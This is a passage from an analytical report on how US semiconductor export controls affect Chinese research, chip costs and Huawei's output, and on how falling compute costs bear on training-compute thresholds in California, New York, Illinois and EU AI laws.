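The Entity List instead names firms and institutions that need a licence to receive certain US goods and technology. A rule extending it to the affiliates of some listed firms is on hold until 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

Congress may soon tighten export controls further. Its leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, though none is law yet. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to be trackable. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt US equipment controls, including a ban on selling China most DUV machines. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*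 (2026) reports that five EU governments have backed Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act.

### Why research could rise or fall

Controls raise the reward for inventing substitutes and send customers to domestic suppliers, whose extra sales help fund research. For instance, Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

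But controls can also make research less productive. Engineers lose machines, components and foreign colleagues they could have learned from, and firms whose sales fall have less to spend on research. Hayakawa and Yang (2025) note in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* that in emerging economies imported technology generally complements firms' own research instead of replacing it.

Export controls can lead a firm to do more research while also cutting it off from inputs and know-how. In the cost model's idea production function, the extra research raises the effort I, while the lost inputs and know-how lower θ, which sets how much progress a given effort produces. Research spending measures only I, but patents depend on both, so a firm could spend more on research and still file fewer patents.

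### More research after the 2007 rule

The best evidence of a rise comes from *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studies a 2007 US rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. A draft of the rule covered 77 product categories. Officials removed 18 of them after reviewing how useful each was to the military, how much of it the United States exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. The paper uses data up to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 restricted products with firms that had imported some of the 18 but none of the 59.

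Relative to the comparison firms, the affected firms' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90%, and their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55%. The table shows what happened to the firms themselves.

| Outcome | Change relative to comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patents related to the restricted goods | +65.1% |
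| Patents on other subjects | +41.6% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

These percentages are approximate, since total patents can't have grown by less than both of the categories that make up the total. The mismatch probably comes from the mathematical transformation that Liu and colleagues used because many firms had no patents.

The result for patents is also more robust than the result for research spending. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a similar one, patents still rose significantly but research spending did not. Another method, which could use far fewer firms, gave increases of similar size, but fewer than half were statistically significant.

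Among domestic suppliers of the restricted goods, patents related to those goods rose by 361%, with no clear change in other patents. But this was a rise from only about two patents a year per hundred suppliers to about nine. Records of who supplied whom began only in 2014, so Liu and colleagues applied the 2014 network to earlier years. Some suppliers may have won their customers because they had already innovated, which would exaggerate the effect.

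### Fewer patents after listing

Chinese firms seem to have innovated less after being added to the Entity List. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), identified 182 listed Chinese firms in a patent database. It compared those added between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sectors that had similar patenting records. After listing, patent applications fell by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when adjusted for quality using citations.

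Firms that had previously worked with US inventors accounted for the whole decline. Listed firms without such ties filed no fewer patents, and in some estimates they filed more. Listing also reduced collaboration with US inventors, so lost know-how is a plausible cause. Another is lost access to American components, which the firms with US ties may have relied on more.

Listing did less harm to firms in the top tenth of their industry by patent stock, and to sectors where China was technologically closer to the United States. It also affected unlisted Chinese firms, whose patents fell slightly in the listed firms' fields and in fields that build on them, but rose modestly in fields whose inventions the listed firms use. This increase fits what Liu and colleagues found for suppliers.

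Firms can patent less without doing less research. Hayakawa and Yang followed Chinese manufacturing and IT firms from 2015 to 2022, also matching listed firms with similar unlisted ones, and found no significant change in research spending. Some earlier studies had reported that listing raised research intensity, the ratio of research spending to total assets. But Hayakawa and Yang found that listed firms' assets fell, which raises the ratio by itself. If a firm keeps spending 10 million yuan on research while its assets fall from 200 million to 160 million yuan, its research intensity rises from 5% to 6.25%.

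A rise in research spending doesn't prove that export controls induced innovation either. The US added Huawei to the list in 2019, and the company's research spending grew by 12% a year between 2018 and 2022, from 101.5 billion yuan to 161.5 billion. But it had grown faster before the listing, by 19% a year between 2015 and 2018.

Together, the two studies suggest that listed firms got less out of their research rather than doing less of it. This reading is tentative because the studies cover different firms and years, and spending could have changed even though the measured change was not statistically significant.

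### Did the controls make equipment scarce?

Controls can induce innovation only if they cause a shortage, or at least the fear of one. For chipmaking equipment, the controls up to 2023 may not have caused much of a shortage. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024 on 32 categories of chips, equipment and materials. It compares exports affected by US controls with exports of other products or to other destinations.

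The controls cut US chip exports to China by 21% but had no significant effect on US equipment exports. Other countries' equipment exports to China rose by an average of 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year. The EU's rose by 139% and Japan's by 65%, and only Taiwan's fell.

Many of these machines were probably for older chips, which the controls didn't target, and some Chinese firms may have bought early because they expected tighter rules. But older machines can also help make advanced chips. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, and some of them produce advanced chips.

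So growth in Chinese chipmaking after 2022 is weak evidence of induced innovation, because imported machines could explain much of it. A weak research response in those years wouldn't be good evidence against induced innovation either. The firms Liu and colleagues studied faced a much clearer shortage, because they couldn't replace most of what they lost by buying from other countries.

### Why the results differ

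The 2007 rule restricted particular goods, and firms that lost access to them could still work with Americans on other things. Listing a company restricts its access to US technology much more broadly and also drives away collaborators. Losing one component would plausibly prompt more research than losing many suppliers and collaborators.

How far behind a firm is probably matters too. Many of the goods in the 2007 rule were electrical equipment and machinery, which Chinese firms may have had a realistic chance of replacing within a few years. EUV lithography took decades to develop, so applying the 49% increase in research to it would be a large extrapolation. Even if research rose that much, a usable machine might be many years away.

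Subsidies make the results harder to interpret. Hayakawa and Yang found that firms facing the strictest licensing policy received more government support after listing, while firms whose applications got case-by-case review mainly built up their inventories. The research a subsidy funds is part of the controls' effect if Beijing paid the subsidy because of them, but not if it would have paid anyway under a plan such as Made in China 2025. A comparison between listed and unlisted firms attributes both kinds of research to the controls whenever subsidies go mainly to listed firms.

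These comparisons also don't measure a country's total innovation. If affected firms hire engineers away from the comparison firms, the gap between them widens even though the country is doing no more research. Similarly, the drop in listed firms' inventions can overstate the harm to their industry. If listed firms produce 30% of an industry's inventions and their output falls by 14%, the industry's total falls by about 4%, or less if unlisted rivals take over some of the work.

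Finally, patents are a poor measure of whether costs have fallen. A firm that loses access to a machine might patent several ways of working without it, but its chips could still cost more to make than before. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation raised productivity. Hayakawa and Yang found a gradual rise in labour productivity at listed firms, but labour is only one part of a chip's cost.

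### Research by the suppliers

Export controls take customers away from the firms that sell to China, which could slow research at the global frontier. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, from a Washington think tank that wants such controls kept to a minimum, models an extreme case in which US chip firms lose all of their sales to China, worth $77 billion a year. It assumes that the firms keep spending 17.7% of revenue on research, so their research budget falls by

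0.177 × $77 billion = $13.6 billion

That is 24% of the $56.2 billion they spent in 2024. In ITIF's mildest case, an Entity List reduces their Chinese sales by a tenth, and their research spending falls by 2.4%.

ITIF considers the fixed share cautious, because when revenue falls, firms usually cut research by a larger percentage. But the model also assumes that nobody else buys the chips that would have gone to China. In 2026 Nvidia couldn't make enough chips for its other customers, so it could sell them much of that output. Its $2.4 billion of sales to China were about 2% of its revenue in the quarter to October.

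CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared research spending at 30 leading chip firms, using their calls with investors to identify which ones the controls had affected. In the two years after the October 2022 controls, the affected firms spent 68% more on research than in the two years before, while the unaffected firms spent 27% more. After the US added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, both groups raised their spending by about 30%.

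CSIS concludes that there is no substantial evidence that the controls harmed innovation, but they may still have done so. The 2022 controls targeted products for AI data centres, and firms selling those products were growing unusually fast, so without the controls they might have raised research spending even more. CSIS lists the AI boom first among its possible explanations. CSIS also chose only firms that were in a leading stock index in September 2024, so it would have missed any firm that the controls had damaged so badly that it dropped out of the index. It cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of US export controls in all industries since 1997, which found lower profitability and employment at American suppliers.

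Toolmakers have more to lose than Nvidia. China accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and for a larger share at Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. Until now the controls seem to have helped European and Japanese toolmakers by diverting Chinese buyers to them, but the MATCH Act would take much of that business away.

### What range to use in a model

The evidence is too mixed to give a single number for induced innovation, but it can set limits. For research effort in the restricted country, a range from no change to a 50% increase covers the results for spending from Hayakawa and Yang and from Liu and colleagues. For the productivity of that research, a range from no change to a 15% loss covers the World Bank's result, if the whole fall in patents came from lower productivity. The pace of progress is then its previous pace multiplied by

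(1 + increase in effort)^λ × (1 − loss of productivity)

The table uses the two values of λ from the earlier discussion of *GATE*, 0.14 and 0.4.

| Increase in research effort | Loss of productivity | λ | Change in the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | Either | −15% |
| 50% | 15% | 0.14 | −10% |
| 50% | 15% | 0.4 | 0% |
| 50% | None | 0.14 | +6% |
| 50% | None | 0.4 | +18% |

A modeller can therefore defend any estimate from 15% slower progress to 18% faster, and should include the possibility of no effect. In *GATE*'s equation, starting from growth of 27.5% a year, these limits would leave performance per dollar after ten years 29% lower or 48% higher than without the controls. If λ were 1, the upper limit would be 50% faster progress, but the shortage of chip engineers makes that unlikely, so the 50% figure is better suited to a stress test.

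The two inputs should be correlated in a Monte Carlo run. A severe control gives firms more reason to do research but also deprives them of more know-how, so large increases in effort should tend to come with large losses of productivity. These partly cancel out, so extreme results are less common than independent draws would suggest. The range should also depend on the policy, with the upper half used for a ban on a component that domestic firms can nearly make already and the lower half for the listing of a firm that relies on American partners.

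A reasonable range for suppliers' research cuts is from zero to the share of revenue they lose. If ASML lost all its Chinese sales and cut its research effort in proportion, by 19%, its progress would slow by 3% to 8%.

All these figures leave out the practice that factories lose when controls reduce their output, and a model has to count that loss separately.

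## Modelling how fast a restricted country's chips get cheaper

Export controls have two opposing effects on how much experience a restricted country's chipmakers gain. Domestic customers who can't buy abroad order from these chipmakers instead, which adds to their output and experience. But the controls also withhold machines and memory, which limits how much they can make. A model with only one of these effects will predict that controls make the country's chips cheaper if it includes the added demand, or more expensive if it includes the supply limits.

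### From home demand to the cost of an operation

The model starts with orders, which equal the size of the home market multiplied by the share that domestic suppliers win. Output is then the smallest of three numbers:

output = min(orders, chips the foundry can make, chips the memory supply can equip)

Output adds to experience, and experienced engineers leave fewer defects on each wafer. If defects land at random, the yield of a die (a single piece of processor silicon) is

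yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Defects reduce yield most for large dies. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of a phone chip's 137 mm² dies work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. The same formula gives 18% for 665 mm² dies, roughly the size in Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C. It gives 35% for 400 mm² dies, roughly the size in the chip's successor, the Ascend 950. The smaller dies would therefore roughly double the yield even with no change in defect density, and attributing that gain to experience in a model would overstate the learning rate.

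The last two steps turn yield into cost:

cost per working chip = (silicon + memory + packaging) / packaging yield

cost per operation per second = cost per working chip / operations per second

The silicon term is the cost of a wafer divided by the number of working dies on it, times the number of dies in a chip. The learning rate for wafers may already include some of the gain from better yield, so a modeller should apply either that rate or a separate yield curve to the silicon, not both.

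### How far behind an entrant starts

The foundry estimates of Goldberg and colleagues give a way to compare a new producer with an established one. Unit cost is proportional to H^(−0.36), where

H = 1 + own output + 0.18 × own output on other nodes + 0.14 × others' output

Suppose a leader has made 1,000 units on a node and an entrant has made none. The leader's H is 1,001 and the entrant's is 141, so the entrant's cost is (1,001/141)^0.36 = 2.0 times the leader's. If the entrant learns nothing from the leader, its H is 1 and its cost is 12 times the leader's. The second row of the table gives both firms 500 units of experience on older nodes.

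| Older-node experience | Entrant's cost relative to the leader's, with spillovers | Without spillovers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 12 |
| 500 units each | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The ratio of 12 is not meaningful, because the constant 1 in H makes it depend on the units. If each unit in the example is a thousand wafers, counting the same output in single wafers raises the 12 to 145 but hardly changes the other three ratios. Real entrants have nearly always made older chips, so the second row is the better guide.

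Setting the spillover weight μ to zero also goes too far, since a cut-off doesn't erase what engineers already know. It is more realistic to freeze the foreign term at the level it had reached when the controls began. Suppose the leader then makes another 1,000 units. With open trade, the entrant would have gained 140 units' worth of experience from them. Under controls it loses that, but protected demand lets it make more chips of its own. It comes out ahead only if

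extra own output > μ × foreign output it can no longer learn from

If protection raises the entrant's output from 100 units to 200, the extra 100 units fall short of the extra 140 it needs to break even, and its cost ends up 3% higher than with open trade. The break-even increase is very uncertain. The 95% interval for μ runs from about 0.03 to 0.25, which puts the increase anywhere from 30 to 250 units.

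Goldberg and colleagues estimated μ from years when knowledge moved fairly freely between countries. They suggest it spread through customers who ordered from several foundries, through toolmakers and through engineers who changed jobs. China's largest foundry, SMIC, now gets 90% of its revenue from China (Tom's Hardware, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*), so it can't learn much from foreign customers. But ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service its machines, and CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that former ASML engineers in Shenzhen have built an EUV machine using parts from older ones. SMIC's μ today is probably below 0.14 but above zero.

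A modeller who thinks spillovers existed and have now stopped should keep the exponent at −0.36. One who thinks they never existed should use the version of the foundry model that leaves them out, which has an exponent of −0.19. With that exponent, the entrant's cost in the second row of the table would be 1.6 times the leader's instead of 2.4 times.

### Limits that experience doesn't remove

An experience curve models cost as falling with each wafer made, regardless of the foundry's machines. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its finest patterns by exposing the same layer several times. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* explains that the extra exposures cause more defects, and that ASML can't sell China its most accurately aligned machines. If each exposure spoils 0.5% of dies, 78% survive 50 exposures but only 61% survive 100. Practice can reduce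 that rate, but a foundry with EUV would still need fewer exposures.

Missing machines can also keep a country from reaching a node at all. SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20%, and doesn't expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade. A teardown of a Huawei phone processor also found continued progress in density but a large gap in efficiency (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

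The model therefore needs a cap on output, a ceiling on yield, and the earliest date each new node could start, none of which a learning rate provides.

### What limited Huawei in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Its breakdown of the 2026 figure shows that Huawei's output depends heavily on memory.

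| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory than HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Together these chips provide 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026.

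Even the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. Each chip needs four stacks of memory, so together they would need nearly a million. But Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume.

Analysts disagree about whether processor wafers are scarce too. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively forecasts that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and calculates that Huawei needs at most 20,000 of them.

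We can check this with the model. About 143 dies of 400 mm² fit on a standard wafer. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites estimates from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that SMIC's 7-nanometre yield is 26%, compared with 90% at TSMC. At 26%, a wafer produces 37 working dies, enough for 18 chips with two dies each. Huawei would then need about 5,000 wafers a month to make its 1.07 million Ascend 950s.

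That is a twelfth of SemiAnalysis's 60,000. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC is aiming for a fivefold increase to 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres, which implies it began with only 20,000. Huawei's AI chips would take a quarter of that, and phone chips and other designers would compete for the rest. So memory was probably the tighter limit for Huawei, while smaller designers may well have been short of wafers.

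#### The Horinger data centre

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, Cottier and Bye studied one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They estimated the site's power from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Epoch AI's chip sales figures to work out which chips it probably contains. They estimated that it holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

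The study supports the view that Chinese computing power is scarce, but it relies on the sales estimates, so it isn't an independent count of Huawei's output. It also provides little evidence about learning at SMIC. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix, so Chinese factories gained practice only in packaging from many of the chips at Horinger. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million 910Bs and 910Cs by March 2026, and a modeller who counted all of them as domestic experience would start the learning curve too far along.

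A building under construction at Horinger should be more informative, because it will reportedly use Ascend 950s, which depend much more on SMIC. Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028, and projects that by then the site's power will have doubled but its computing capacity will have grown by only about three-quarters (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026). One reason is that the Ascend 950DT, though easier to manufacture than Huawei's older 910C, does about half as many 8-bit operations as an H100, while Epoch AI rates the 910C at 0.76 of an H100.

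Epoch AI estimates the cost of the site at $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. This figure doesn't help estimate chip prices, because it works out to about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction, regardless of which chips are installed.

### Yield, cost and price

CXMT's memory yields are as low as SMIC's processor yields. CXMT planned to start making HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, with only 20% to 30% of its chips working, according to a Reuters report cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). SK hynix's yield is about 70%.

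The table compares how much each yield affects the modelled cost of an Ascend 950DT with 96 gigabytes of memory. The inputs are a wafer cost of $10,000, packaging at $1,000 with a yield of 80%, and memory at $15 per gigabyte for a producer with a 70% yield. They are illustrative, so the comparison between rows is more reliable than the dollar amounts. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia's B200.

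| SMIC's yield | CXMT's yield | Cost per working chip | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 25% | $7,000 | $14,000 |
| 90% | 25% | $6,500 | $13,000 |
| 26% | 70% | $3,700 | $7,400 |
| 90% | 70% | $3,200 | $6,500 |
| Nvidia B200 | | $6,400 | $2,600 |

Raising SMIC's yield to TSMC's level would cut the cost of Huawei's chip by only 7%, whereas raising CXMT's yield to SK hynix's level would cut it by almost half. With both improvements, Huawei's chip would cost half as much to make as Nvidia's B200, but each operation would still cost 2.5 times as much because the B200 does about five times as many. Closing the rest of the gap would take better designs and denser nodes.

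CXMT's yield could roughly double by the end of 2028. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. If capacity rises steadily between those dates, cumulative output will grow about eightfold during 2027 and 2028. At the 20% learning rate that Irwin and Klenow found for older memory chips, cost per working chip would roughly halve. If the whole saving came from yield, yield would rise from 25% to about 49%. At a steady 100,000 wafers a month after that, it would reach 70% in about 2031. Stacking may follow a different learning curve from ordinary memory, and the forecast also depends on CXMT getting the machines it needs.

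#### Why prices don't show this

A learning curve fitted to recent Chinese chip or wafer prices would be badly misleading, because these prices have been rising. By May 2026 the price of the 950PR had reportedly risen by about 20% because of strong demand. In September CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) reported that Chinese firms had raised the prices of new AI chips by as much as 50% as memory became more expensive. SMIC has also raised its wafer prices, and its gross margin rose from 20.1% to 25.3% in one quarter.

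Even the current price of Huawei's chips is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs $20,000, in which case Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. But Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026 is about $12 billion, or only $8,000 for each of its 1.5 million chips. At that price, the B300 would offer only about 1.4 times as many operations per dollar. The 950DT's true price is probably in between, since the average includes cheaper models and the revenue may exclude chips that Huawei keeps for its own data centres.

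### The case for protected demand

For decades the Chinese government pressed companies to buy domestic chips, but they mostly preferred foreign ones. CSIS argues that the controls succeeded where this pressure had failed, because buyers now fear being cut off. It cites a TrendForce projection that domestic suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. The figures are lower in a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, whose firms spent 30% of their AI chip budgets on local products in June and planned to spend 46% over the following year.

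Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China in the quarter to October, so its chief executive's claim that its share of the market there is zero can't be literally true.

The extra orders have reached many firms. Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, and at least nine Chinese designers have passed 10,000 in shipments or orders. SMIC went from using 68.1% of its capacity in early 2023 to 93.7% in the second quarter of 2026, by which time its profit had nearly tripled in a year. Chinese toolmakers benefited too. CSIS puts their share of the home market at 35% in 2025, up from 25% in 2024, though Bernstein's estimate for 2026 is closer to a quarter.

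Volume could also help Chinese firms find a way around the missing machines. Huawei plans to stack two layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without a denser node. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. Epoch AI points out that making chips for tens of millions of phones will provide a lot of production experience before the first AI chip uses the technique in 2030. Export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Huawei's software may also improve with use, since Chinese AI developers who have to work with its chips find and report the software's faults.

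*China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei's Ascend 960DT is now due in early 2027, three quarters ahead of the original plan. An earlier launch doesn't show how many Huawei can make, though.

### The case for equipment and memory limits

Additional orders add production experience only if a lack of orders was limiting output. That may have been true of SMIC in 2023, when almost a third of its capacity was idle, though much of that capacity was for older chips. It is much less true now, because when production lines are full and HBM is scarce, more orders mostly raise prices.

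Higher prices can fund new capacity, but not necessarily the kind AI chips need. CXMT had a gross margin of about 85% in the first half of 2026 without selling HBM in volume. It can easily afford to expand, but it has little commercial reason to move wafers from ordinary memory to HBM at a 25% yield unless Huawei or the government makes it worthwhile.

Epoch AI's forecast of what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone shows the limit moving from memory to the processor.

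| Nvidia's lead over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total computing power | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |

Chinese memory makers catch up quickly in this forecast, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, which cancels most of the benefit. Huawei would produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling in ten times as much HBM as the domestic supply would raise that share to only 11%.

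The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would still leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is plausible on Epoch AI's figures only if we count just the chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If we include chips with memory from any source, Nvidia's lead in 2026 is about 25-fold.

The evidence suggests that equipment and memory limits will dominate for the next two or three years. Protected demand seems to matter most in HBM, where Chinese firms are just starting out and are adding capacity, and in packaging, where they already have expertise and can still buy most of the tools. It matters least in processor manufacturing, where more practice on N+3 would make only a small part of the chip cheaper. What happens after 2030 is much less certain, because it depends on whether LogicFolding works on large,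 hot chips.

### Observations that would settle the dispute

| What to watch | If volume matters most | If equipment and memory limits dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output of chips with HBM in 2027, once the foreign stockpile is gone | Passes the 750,000 of 2026 | Stays lower while prices rise |
| CXMT's HBM yield at the end of 2028 | About 50% or more | Still near 30% |
| SMIC's N+3 yield, for dies of one size | About 50% once its experience has grown sevenfold | Levels off well before that |
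| Costs in packaging and in processor manufacturing | Fall at similar rates for similar growth in output | Fall faster in packaging, where China can still buy most tools |
| SMIC's AI chip output if Nvidia resumes H200 sales to China | Falls as customers switch | Stays the same, though prices fall |

The comparison between packaging and processor manufacturing is the most useful of these, because both have protected demand but only one lacks the best machines for its work. The H200 test would be the cleanest, but it may never happen, since Beijing is discouraging firms from buying American chips. The first result will probably come from Huawei's output in 2027. Analysts will need to count chips with HBM separately from those with slower memory, because Huawei could keep increasing its total output by making more 950PRs even if the supply of HBM fell.

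## Using uncertain cost forecasts in chip policy

A cost forecast is good enough for a decision if every plausible cost would lead to the same choice. This is sometimes true for decisions about compute thresholds, subsidies for a second chip supplier and monitoring chip production. When it isn't, the choice often depends on an assumption other than the cost forecast.

### What it costs to reach a threshold

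Many AI laws apply to models whose training used more than a set number of operations, usually 10^26. The chips for that much computing cost

chip cost = operations × price per chip / (operations per second × utilisation × lifetime)

An H100 costs about $26,000 and has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second. If it runs at 40% of that speed for four years, it performs about 5 × 10^22 operations in its lifetime. So 10^26 operations would take the full lifetimes of about 2,000 H100s, which cost about $52 million.

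A developer needs access to more money than this, because nobody spends four years training a model. Finishing in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s, which cost $845 million to buy, though the run uses only a sixteenth of their lifetimes. Renting them takes 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million to $246 million at the $2 to $3.50 an hour that specialist cloud firms charge. Rent also covers servers, electricity and the provider's profit.

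The table shows how far the $52 million could fall in five years.

| Forecast | Gain in performance per dollar | Chip cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 66% a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval | 12.6-fold | $4 million |
| 49% a year, its central estimate | 7.3-fold | $7 million |
| 36% a year, the bottom of the interval | 4.7-fold | $11 million |
| Experience curve, with slower growth in output | 2.4-fold | $21 million |
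| Long-run trend, allowing for future shocks | 4.0-fold (1.1 to 15) | $13 million ($3.5 million to $47 million) |

Smaller number formats could lower these costs further. The laws count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer who trains at 8 bits can reach 10^26 operations at about half the cost. Epoch AI's series adjusts for the number of bits, so this saving would come on top of the gains in the table.

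### The thresholds in law

California's threshold is 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. New York and Illinois use the same number in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that better computing technology and more investment could bring more developers under the law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

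The choice of forecast makes little difference for the heavier duties, though. A start-up with revenue of $20 million stays below the revenue limit whether the chips for its training run cost $4 million or $21 million. The forecast matters more for the lighter duties, such as publishing a transparency report with each new model, which apply to any developer above 10^26.

The EU is more exposed to falling costs because its threshold is lower and has no revenue test. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties. The chips for such a model cost about $5 million today and would cost between $400,000 and $1.1 million in five years across Epoch AI's interval.

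The European Commission can change this threshold, and under Article 51 it must do so when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold in mid-2025 to ease the burden on their own firms. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

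A threshold set in dollars would automatically correspond to more operations as hardware improved. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, covered only models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. On the assumptions above, $100 million of H100s can perform 1.9 × 10^26 operations. After five years of 49% annual growth, the same money would pay for 1.4 × 10^27 operations.

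A dollar threshold needs a definition of cost, and it is harder for an outsider to check than a threshold in operations. A training run of 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million if the developer counts only the wear on its own chips, and more if it rents them. Google could report a lower cost than its rivals for the same run, because it pays no Nvidia margin on its own chips.

### How software progress changes the threshold

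Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise a fixed threshold, because it lets developers the law was never meant to cover reach it. But better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes this second point about California's law. It cites a historical doubling of algorithmic efficiency every 16 months, or an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a roughly threefold improvement a year in the cost of running models. Neither is a reliable estimate for training new frontier models, but they show how much depends on this rate. The table assumes hardware improves by 49% a year.

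| Algorithmic progress | Operations needed to match a 10^26 model after five years | Chip cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | $7 million |
| Doubles every 16 months | 7 × 10^24 | $530,000 |
| Threefold a year | 4 × 10^23 | $29,000 |

At the faster rate of software progress, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with fewer than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in just over two years, compared with about four and a half years at the slower rate. After five years, the number of operations needed differs 18-fold between the two rates, while the hardware forecasts, which range from $4 million to $21 million, differ about fivefold. The rate of software progress is therefore the more important unknown for predicting who can build a model of a given capability.

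Developers can also get around a training threshold without any new algorithms. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes how a company could train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold. California's law would still apply to the company, because the law's definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who has trained a frontier model, but the smaller model might not count as one. Ansari also notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation, and that giving a model more computing power each time it runs can make it more capable.

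A legislature therefore has to decide what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to pick out the few richest developers should rise as hardware gets cheaper, but one meant to pick out dangerous models may need to fall. In that second case, tests of what a model can do would be a better guide than hardware or software trends.

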